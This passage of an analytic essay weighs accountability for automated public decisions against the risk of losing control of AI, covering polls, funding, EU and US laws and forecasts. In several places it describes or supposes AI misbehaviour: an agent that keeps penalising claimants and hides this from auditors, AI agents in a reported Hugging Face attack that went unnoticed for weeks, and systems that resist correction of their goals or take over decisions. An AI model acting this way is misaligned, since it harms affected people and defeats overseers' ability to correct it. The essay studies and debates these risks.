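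She had a recent example in the voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies had signed at the White House two days before that interview. In Bovens's terms, voluntary standards lack a forum that can impose consequences, so a company that breaks them faces none unless it also breaks a law.

Malik finds the same pattern in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which an atomic war ends when an enlightened elite sets up a world government without asking anyone. "The governed will show their consent by silence," says its King Egbert. Malik uses the term "Egbert manoeuvre" for the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, out of reach of democratic pressure.

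His example is OpenAI. In 2015 Altman told a journalist that the world would be in a bad place if only a few people controlled AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it kept the model's inner workings secret, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said this was to prevent misuse. But an email that OpenAI later published shows that Sutskever had told Elon Musk long before the release that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed. The founders evidently expected from early on to become less open. They may also have sincerely feared misuse, but the emails don't settle this.

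Some of this secrecy is justified, because criminals would use a published model that can break into well-protected computers. But a company can withhold a model from the public and still let inspectors examine it in confidence, as banks do with their regulators. Malik's criticism is much stronger against companies that refuse both public release and confidential inspection.

It is less clear that companies get light rules because of fear of catastrophe. At the White House signing, Trump talked about America's "very big lead" in AI and how to keep it. Rivalry with other countries may explain voluntary standards at least as well as talk of extinction does. According to Franzen, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 asking for more outside observers of AI laboratories. That request suggests he is not trying to avoid scrutiny, although a company might well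 prefer observers it helped choose.

### Does an interest in a claim make it less true?

The science writer Philip Ball goes further than Gebru's charge about regulation. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that people in the industry have mostly made wrong predictions, and that working in it makes them less reliable.

A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it, as when a drug company says its vaccine works. But the company's interest does affect how much evidence its statement provides, and a small calculation shows why.

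Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger. If companies would warn about it nine times in ten whether or not the danger were real, their warning is worthless as evidence, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Now suppose that a researcher would lose her career by speaking out. She would do so half the time if the danger were real and one time in ten if it were not. After she speaks, the estimate should rise to about 36 percent:

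(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

The numbers are invented, but they give a reason to pay most attention to warnings from people who have something to lose by giving them. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Ball reports in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Campaigners who want a ban are asking governments to end much of what these companies do.

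Sincere people can still be wrong, and their warnings may not be independent. If ten researchers got their fears from one another, their ten warnings should count for little more than one. Ball thinks the industry has told its story for so long that it now seems to believe it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a conference on the threats of very capable AI to a service in somebody else's church.

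The same suspicion can also be raised against people on any side. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, says, much as Gebru does, that everyone who tells the story of human extinction is "selling you something", but he then promises "the most magical age in human history". Sorota, who thinks people should defer less to machines, heads research at the office of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Such suspicions do not refute anyone's argument. Gebru's version is also hard to test, because she told Duran first that companies had amplified the danger as they prepared to sell shares, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell them.

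Some of the evidence does not depend on what companies want people to believe. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without pay, and Hugging Face had its own reasons to find out what happened.

Self-interest matters most in the step from "this technology is dangerous" to "so leave it to us", because the people making that argument would gain power from it. One can accept that the technology is dangerous without agreeing that they should control it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and asks why anyone lets private companies hold such power.

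### Who decides what gets built?

O'Sullivan also objects to the word "alignment". He argues that when researchers call AI a control problem, they assume that someone will build superhuman AI, and they ask only how engineers can make it do what people want. In his view, whether anyone should build it, who should own it and whose wishes it should serve are questions of values that the public should settle in a democracy. He concludes that describing AI as a technical problem takes a political decision away from the public while appearing neutral.

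Müller and Spielkamp likewise complain that people stop asking what kinds of AI they want, from whom and within what limits, and start asking how to align a superintelligence they assume is coming. The essay *AI Risks* (2023) had already described the debate as "a contest about control and power".

O'Sullivan argues that OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed who really makes the decisions. The non-profit board that controlled the company tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers. Microsoft, the main funder, had no formal power over the board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who went with him. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan infers that it was all about profit, but these events can't prove that, since employees may have had many different reasons for threatening to leave. They do show that the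 board's legal authority gave it little power against the company's staff and main funder, and the public had no say in Altman's dismissal or his return.

Better alignment would not have changed that, and it can make things worse. If the imaginary benefits agency told its AI agent to pay out as little as the law allows, claimants would be better off with a clumsy agent than with one that did exactly what the agency wanted.

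On the other hand, a public decision about AI only has an effect if the AI complies. If parliament forbids the agent to penalise people for moving house, but the agent keeps doing it and hides this from the auditors, the vote has changed nothing. Political control increasingly depends on technical control, although technical control cannot replace it.

The argument also doesn't apply to many of the people who worry most about losing control. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence are asking whether anyone should build it, which is the question O'Sullivan wants people to ask. His argument is stronger against executives who treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable.

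The critics disagree about technical language. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh describes the Hugging Face breach as a chain of poor human decisions, and wants people to talk about AI as engineering instead of mythology. Khlaaf similarly appeals to established risk assessment. A technical inquiry need not hide who was responsible, since engineers who investigate a collapsed bridge also ask who approved the design.

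### What happens to people who get used to deferring

Sorota argues that people who let machines make everyday decisions stop practising judgement and objection, the habits a society would need to resist a dangerous AI system. He concludes that a public that defers to machines now will be unable to take back control when much more is at stake, because by then "the muscle of civic agency will have already atrophied".

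Unlike the other arguments, this one gives people who mainly fear loss of control a reason to care about accountability first. Müller and Spielkamp describe a related path, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. They think this path to the collapse of civilisation is about as plausible as misalignment but gets far less attention.

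Sorota's evidence is suggestive at best. He cites a Pew Research Center study that found people open far fewer links when Google shows an AI summary, and often stop searching. But someone who accepts an AI summary about a recipe may still contest a wrongful debt notice.

He also writes that by the 1970s many Soviet citizens had learned to feel helpless before the bureaucracy, and that they struggled to take part constructively when Mikhail Gorbachev opened up politics in the 1980s. But they had also lived under a state that punished dissent, which probably did more to silence them than lack of practice did. And by the end of the 1980s, huge crowds were demonstrating for independence in the Baltic republics, after some forty years under the same system.

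Experiments on automation bias are more relevant, since they show teachers and other professionals deferring to a machine on individual decisions. They do not show whether people lose the ability to judge after years of deferring. Testing that would require following the same caseworkers for years, ideally alongside others who still decide claims without a machine.

The American public does not seem very deferential so far. In October 2026 a large audience attended a People's AI Assembly in New York, where the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable. But much of the public's anger is about data centres, which people can see, whereas a claimant whose score is wrong may never learn that she has been scored.

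## Has concern about superintelligence crowded out action on present harms?

A claimant who never learns that software scored her doesn't know there is anything to protest. Some critics think warnings about superintelligence make her position worse by drawing the limited attention of the public, donors and legislators to the wrong danger, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. O'Sullivan applies it to regulators. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* applied it to public debate, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that year that the warnings also divert money.

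These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them. If they are true, we would expect people who read about extinction to worry less about faulty AI decisions. We would also expect foundations to move grants from present harms to superintelligence, and legislators to neglect rules on ordinary AI decisions while they write rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a law can fail even when most of the public wants it.

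### What people worry about after reading of extinction

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their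 impact would be.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had registered, which was 69. Without the correction, three or four of those would look like real effects at the usual 5 percent threshold even if the headlines did nothing.

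| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Final study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, but five of the six are positive. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even just after reading about extinction.

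The exception was the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The result only just missed significance after the correction. The final study, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in the second, found no such drop. Its published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is not very likely.

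Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately afterwards. People can say that biased decisions matter without ever writing to a legislator about them. One group did read only about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi report effect sizes only for the extinction headlines, so these do not show whether reading about bias makes people worry less about extinction. Hoes words the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

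### What moves people to act

People can worry about AI without acting on it, so campaigners care more about what gets people to sign a petition or call a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. This format keeps people from calling every message important, which they can do when they rate messages one at a time.

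Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. The method produces only relative scores, so a message that came last may still persuade some people. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI. They take extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will build support for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks.

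Here present harms draw attention to future ones, which is close to the opposite of distraction. Trippenbach and colleagues add some evidence from internet searches. Few people looked up "AI regulation" before late August 2025, even after the open letters of 2023. Searches rose when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

None of the six themes was about unaccountable decisions. The closest was inequality, which people also often picked as the least persuasive. So neither danger in this dispute seems very effective at getting people to act, and if anything is drawing public attention away from refused benefit claims, concern about jobs and children is more likely to be the cause than concern about extinction.

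### What the polls can and cannot settle

Polls from 2026 mostly find people worried about several things at once. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

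The survey let people call both important, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose. It found in September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, however, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The 52 percent can't be counted as votes for accountability, because someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would give the same answer as someone who fears a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

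Trends are a better test, because if one worry displaced the other, one should fall as the other rises. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Both worries grew, probably because AI became more capable and visible.

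General unease has grown less steadily. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year of the open letters and the first full year of ChatGPT. The share was again 52 percent in June 2026, after three years of warnings about extinction.

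People who are concerned about AI also do not necessarily treat it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When the public cares only mildly about an issue, organised interests have more influence over what happens. The history of the laws below fits this pattern fairly well.

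### Money and advocacy

Critics have a stronger case when they say that the two causes are unequally funded. Müller and Spielkamp complain of "outsized resources" and point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American donor with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research as of 2023. They define effective altruism as trying to do good through evidence and impartial calculation.

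Work on present harms has received much smaller grants. Between 2019 and 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of its main funders, gave about $6.8 million to three of the best-known groups: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the institute that Timnit Gebru runs. That is about 2 percent of Open Philanthropy's total. Work on superintelligence almost certainly had the richer funder, but the 2 percent figure exaggerates the gap, because it compares one donor's whole programme with grants to three organisations, and many universities and civil rights groups work on present harms with money from elsewhere.

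An unequal split does not show that one cause took money from the other. Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety research for years before the public dispute began, and there is no reason to think it would otherwise have funded audits of benefits software. The better test is whether funders of work on present harms cut back when warnings of extinction became prominent in spring 2023. Ford and MacArthur gave the three groups about $3.5 million in the four years before 2023 and about $3.3 million in 2023 alone. Ford made its two largest grants of that year, $1.33 million and $1.1 million, in August, after both open letters. In November, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

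| | Work on existential risk | Work on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Known funding | $336 million from Open Philanthropy, by 2023 | $6.8 million from Ford and MacArthur to three groups, 2019 to 2023 |
| Further pledges | | More than $200 million from ten foundations, November 2023 |

These figures stop in 2023, and some of the grants must have been in preparation before the letters appeared. They also leave out company spending. Twitter disbanded its AI ethics team in November 2022 and Microsoft disbanded one by early March 2023, but both did so during wider layoffs and before the first open letter. The figures don't count people either. A talented graduate who takes a well-paid job in alignment research might otherwise have studied discrimination in hiring software, and this seems the most likely way for one cause to weaken the other without anyone noticing.

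Advocates can also crowd one another out of legislators' schedules. Müller and Spielkamp give an example from the US Senate, where Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a policy adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the chamber's work on AI policy. This gave one donor unusual access, but it is less clear that it changed the agenda. Only one of the nine forums the senators held in late 2023 was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", a phrase from its title. The others covered subjects including jobs, elections, privacy and high-impact uses of AI.

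The international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is a better example of the crowding out that critics describe. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered a range of other subjects, including democracy and fairness. The British government defended this by arguing that existing national and international bodies could deal with present harms. The next large summits, in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, turned to jobs, investment and public benefit, and safety researchers in turn complained that their concerns were being neglected.

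Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic of many claims about AI, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence did not show that concern about superintelligence distracted either individuals or the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were mostly unwilling to work together. His statement carries some weight because people seldom give up a public position that helped make their name, but he was giving a judgement about the effect on policy and had not measured it.

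### Where the laws place their duties

His example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of safety tests. It also told the health department to plan for the use of automated systems in public benefits, including notice to recipients, checks for unjust refusals, and appeals to a human reviewer. These provisions addressed cases like that of the claimant at the imaginary benefits agency. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so people concerned about frontier models and people concerned about benefits claims both lost it.

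Other laws divide the duties less evenly.

| Law or bill | Duties on frontier models | Duties on ordinary decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Report large training runs and safety tests | Plans and guidance on benefits, hiring, housing and policing | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents, secure the model | Good data, records and human oversight for high-risk uses | Model duties enforceable since August 2026; high-risk duties begin December 2027 and August 2028 |
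| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None specific | Remedies and ways to challenge decisions that affect human rights | Short of the five ratifications it needed at the end of 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | None | Due to begin January 2027 |
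| Colorado's AI law (2024) | None | Guard against discrimination, explain refusals, offer an appeal | Legislators postponed the start to June 2026 and planned a rewrite |
| Klobuchar-Thune bill (US, 2023) | None specific | Reports on systems that decide about jobs, credit, housing or health care | Lapsed January 2025 without a vote of the full Senate |

The last column seems to support the distraction hypothesis. The duties on frontier models are mostly in force or about to begin, apart from those in the revoked order, while nearly all the duties on ordinary decisions are late, lapsed or waiting for a rewrite. Fear of superintelligence could have produced this pattern by drawing legislators away from present harms. Finding out whether it did requires looking at who held up the rules on ordinary decisions, and why.

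### Who delayed Europe's rules

The EU's delay matters most because the AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It treats many ordinary decisions as high-risk, including some about public benefits. Legislators postponed the rules for uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties for AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices, now begin in August 2028.

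Part of the reason was practical. The easiest way for companies to show that they comply with the act is to follow technical standards, which the European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August. The first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, appeared only in October 2026. An employer could reasonably complain about having to meet requirements before the standards for meeting them were finished.

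Companies wanted more than time for standards. Euronews (2025) reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland had also suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting that June, and that the Czech Republic had asked for one of at least two years.

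The Commission refused at first, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed the delay itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amended act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

The case for the delay was about cost and competition. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as supporting companies while they comply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recalls the talk of "burden reduction" and of protecting Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she complains that legislators only gave themselves more time when they should have fixed this. Campaigners for stricter rules would disagree with her about the act, but neither she nor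 the companies wanted a delay to let officials concentrate on superintelligence.

The business leaders had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, and they did not get it. This may have practical explanations rather than reflect favouritism towards the concern about control. The model rules had begun to apply in August 2025, a month after the letter, and the Commission had a code of practice ready for companies to follow in place of standards. The model rules also bind far fewer companies, since a hospital or a bank that sorts applicants with software has to follow the high-risk rules but doesn't train frontier models.

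The legislators still acted on some present harms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments banned more uses of AI and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement. One of the new bans covers "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people.

The act's early history also counts against the idea that rules for powerful models crowd out rules for other AI systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Member states and the Parliament added one during negotiations, after ChatGPT's release, and kept the high-risk rules.

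### Why narrow laws pass more easily

American state laws also differ in how many organisations they cover. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, which only a handful of companies meet. Colorado's law covers employers, lenders, landlords, insurers, hospitals and schools that use AI for important decisions. They would have to explain refusals and hear appeals, and many of them pressed for changes, as did technology companies and the state's governor. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on a new version, so they delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to give themselves another session.

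The federal government added to the pressure in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name, objecting to its ban on algorithmic discrimination. He gives rivalry with China as a reason for not slowing AI down, and that rivalry would weaken rules on present harms as well as rules on superintelligence.

Politicians have rejected bills on frontier models too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. Two weeks after that, he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. The last two decisions seem to support the distraction hypothesis only when taken alone, because California's rules against discrimination by hiring software took effect between them, on 1 October 2025. New York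 had also required its state agencies to disclose their automated decision tools a year before its governor signed the RAISE Act.

The Klobuchar-Thune bill cleared a Senate committee in July 2024 but went no further, and Congress passed no frontier safety law in its place. By the time the bill lapsed, Congress had passed very little AI legislation of any kind.

These failures occurred despite public support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But people who support regulation in a poll may not base their vote on it, while a hospital association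 that expects large compliance costs will send representatives to the hearings.

Causes other than concern about superintelligence therefore explain most of what happened to the laws. In Europe, these were missing standards and organised business opposition. In the United States, they were similar opposition and a president hostile to regulation. Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act also show that concern about powerful models can add to a law without displacing its other parts, which is a modest form of mutual support. A subtler form of crowding out is harder to rule out. A legislator who wants to be seen doing something about AI may choose a law that binds five companies over one that binds 50,000, and then do nothing more. Fear of superintelligence would have given that legislator a reason to choose the narrower law. Even so, if an automated system refuses a European a benefit next year,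 that person will lack the act's high-risk protections mainly because companies and governments asked for more time and the standards were late.

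## Why do others put loss of control first?

Many people who fear losing control of AI also take faulty benefit decisions seriously. Brauner and Chan, who both helped write the one-sentence statement on extinction and gather signatures for it, cite the Dutch benefits scandal in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) as an example of harm AI already causes. They want governments to work on both dangers. Others argue that loss of control should come first, because a society can recover from a benefits scandal but might never recover from losing control of AI.

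### A mistake nobody can correct

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the story of King Midas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) to explain why the danger is severe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) retells it. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. He got what he asked for rather than what he wanted, and the wish did so much damage because it was so powerful. If the imaginary benefits agency tells a weak AI agent to clear the backlog, the worst the agent can do is refuse everybody. The same mistake in a system that runs payments and power grids could harm a whole country.

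People who put loss of control first doubt that anyone could correct a mistaken goal in a highly capable AI system, because the system would have a reason to stop people from changing it. Swoboda and colleagues write that humanity probably gets "only one chance" to respond correctly.

If people permanently lost control of AI, they would also lose their means of correcting the mistake. Other failures can also cause irreversible harm. Some people killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices, but Australia kept its courts, press and elections, and eventually used them to end the scheme. Engineers similarly made boilers and aircraft safer by investigating each disaster and changing the next design.

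Learning from mistakes also requires people to notice them. Futrelle (2026) argues this in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the American left-wing magazine *The Nation*. He compares the summer's incidents to a cockroach in the kitchen, which usually means there are more. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, who felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that later groups of agents will hide what they do better, so there may be no equally clear warning before it is too late. Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement, but her worry about hidden failures is reasonable, since OpenAI took weeks or months to notice agents that had made little effort to hide.

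Futrelle's article also complicates the charge that talk of catastrophe serves the companies. He concludes that governments should "regulate aggressively", which is nearly the opposite of the self-regulation that Gebru suspects executives want.

Yoshua Bengio concludes more modestly that, with so much at stake, uncertainty about the risks is reason enough to research them more. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), he interprets the disagreement among AI researchers as a sign that this uncertainty is great. Someone could agree with him and still spend more on fixing benefits systems than on that research.

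### Who answers for a system nobody can direct?

Another argument is that accountability depends on control. If nobody can stop the benefits agency's AI agent, parliament can still force the director to resign, but that won't help the next claimant.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how people could lose control without a sudden revolt. If AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people will probably hand over most decisions where competence matters. AI systems might also use their abilities to take over decisions that nobody meant to give them. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future. The same page makes the good counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. For example, a driver with a navigation app still chooses where to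 go.

The driver keeps her power only because she can ignore the app. An earlier article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* argued that ignoring or unplugging AI would become much harder as it became more valuable. An excerpt in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* suggests that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

Accountability needs some control, but this alone does not make loss of control the main risk, because it also matters how likely the loss is. Elections need electricity, for example, but few people would call power cuts the main threat to democracy.

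### Multiplying harm by probability

The calculation that people use to warn of extinction can also compare the two dangers by their expected loss:

expected loss = probability × harm

Suppose accountability for automated decisions has a 95 percent chance of failing, and that this failure would cause society 1 unit of harm a year for ten years. The expected harm is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5 units. Suppose also that losing control of AI would cause 1,000 units of harm. Loss of control then has the higher expected harm only if its probability is above 0.95 percent, since 0.0095 × 1,000 is also 9.5.

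This treats the two risks as separate, but weak accountability might itself make loss of control more likely, for example if no regulator can force a company to fix a dangerous model. Suppose weak accountability accounts for half a percentage point of the probability of losing control. That is 0.005 × 1,000, or 5 units, which count toward both risks. Fixing accountability would then save 14.5 units, the original 9.5 plus these 5.

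| Probability of losing control | Units saved by preventing loss of control | Units saved by fixing accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 14.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 14.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 14.5 |

With the link included, preventing loss of control saves more than fixing accountability only if the probability of loss of control is above 1.45 percent. At 1 percent, loss of control is still the larger risk by itself (10 units against 9.5), but fixing accountability would save more. Adding the two savings together would count the 5 shared units twice.

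All of these numbers are invented, and the 1,000 is the most arbitrary. If losing control did 100,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be higher even at a probability of about one in 10,000. Counting everyone who might ever live can make the harm so large that almost any probability is enough.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your money and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You don't believe him, but he can always promise more, until the reward multiplied by its tiny probability exceeds the money in your wallet. Most people would sensibly refuse, so there must be something wrong with letting tiny chances of vast outcomes decide what we do. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, although nobody has found an obvious place to set it. Another is to limit how much any outcome can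 count.

This is a good objection to arguments that rely on a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, but many people who fear loss of control think the chance is far higher. Hubinger, for example, puts it above 10 percent within a decade. If he is right, the calculation does not have to include future generations or astronomical numbers.

Others think he is badly wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport writes that superintelligence is many key innovations away and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

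Someone who can't decide between them could assume that the chance is 10 percent if Newport is wrong and zero if he is right. The probability would then fall below the original threshold of 0.95 percent only if she were more than 90 percent confident that Newport is right. That is a lot of confidence in any claim about what engineers won't manage to build, though she might also think 10 percent is far too high even if Newport is wrong.

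Someone could also consider loss of control the greater danger and still choose to spend the next year working on accountability, if accountability is easier to improve. Suppose a year of work would lower the probability of losing control from 2 to 1.9 percent, which would save 1 unit. If the same work would lower the chance of an accountability failure from 95 to 75 percent, it would save 2 units, even ignoring the link between the two dangers.

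### How much time is there to prepare?

A government can correct a benefits system after it has seriously harmed people, but it has to prepare for loss of control beforehand. Brauner and Chan argue that even twenty years would be little time to build the global institutions this needs. The European Union's experience supports them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its delayed duties begin in August 2028, seven years later, even though the member countries already shared a parliament and a court.

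The argument is much more urgent if very capable AI is only a year or two away. METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on that timing. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model itself can run.

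In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later.

The trend seems more reliable than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be from 12 to 62 hours. The analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling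 time as well.

It is less certain that these tasks represent ordinary work. METR also gave models tasks that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

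In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. If real work improved as fast as METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be much longer.

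The shortest forecasts rely heavily on another METR study, which estimated in early November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect that in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI that it would rather use than the world's best human AI researchers. Before the study, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. They took the surprise as a reason to expect faster progress, but it also shows that their models can be badly wrong.

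Their main evidence is hard to check. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the study and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to speed up.

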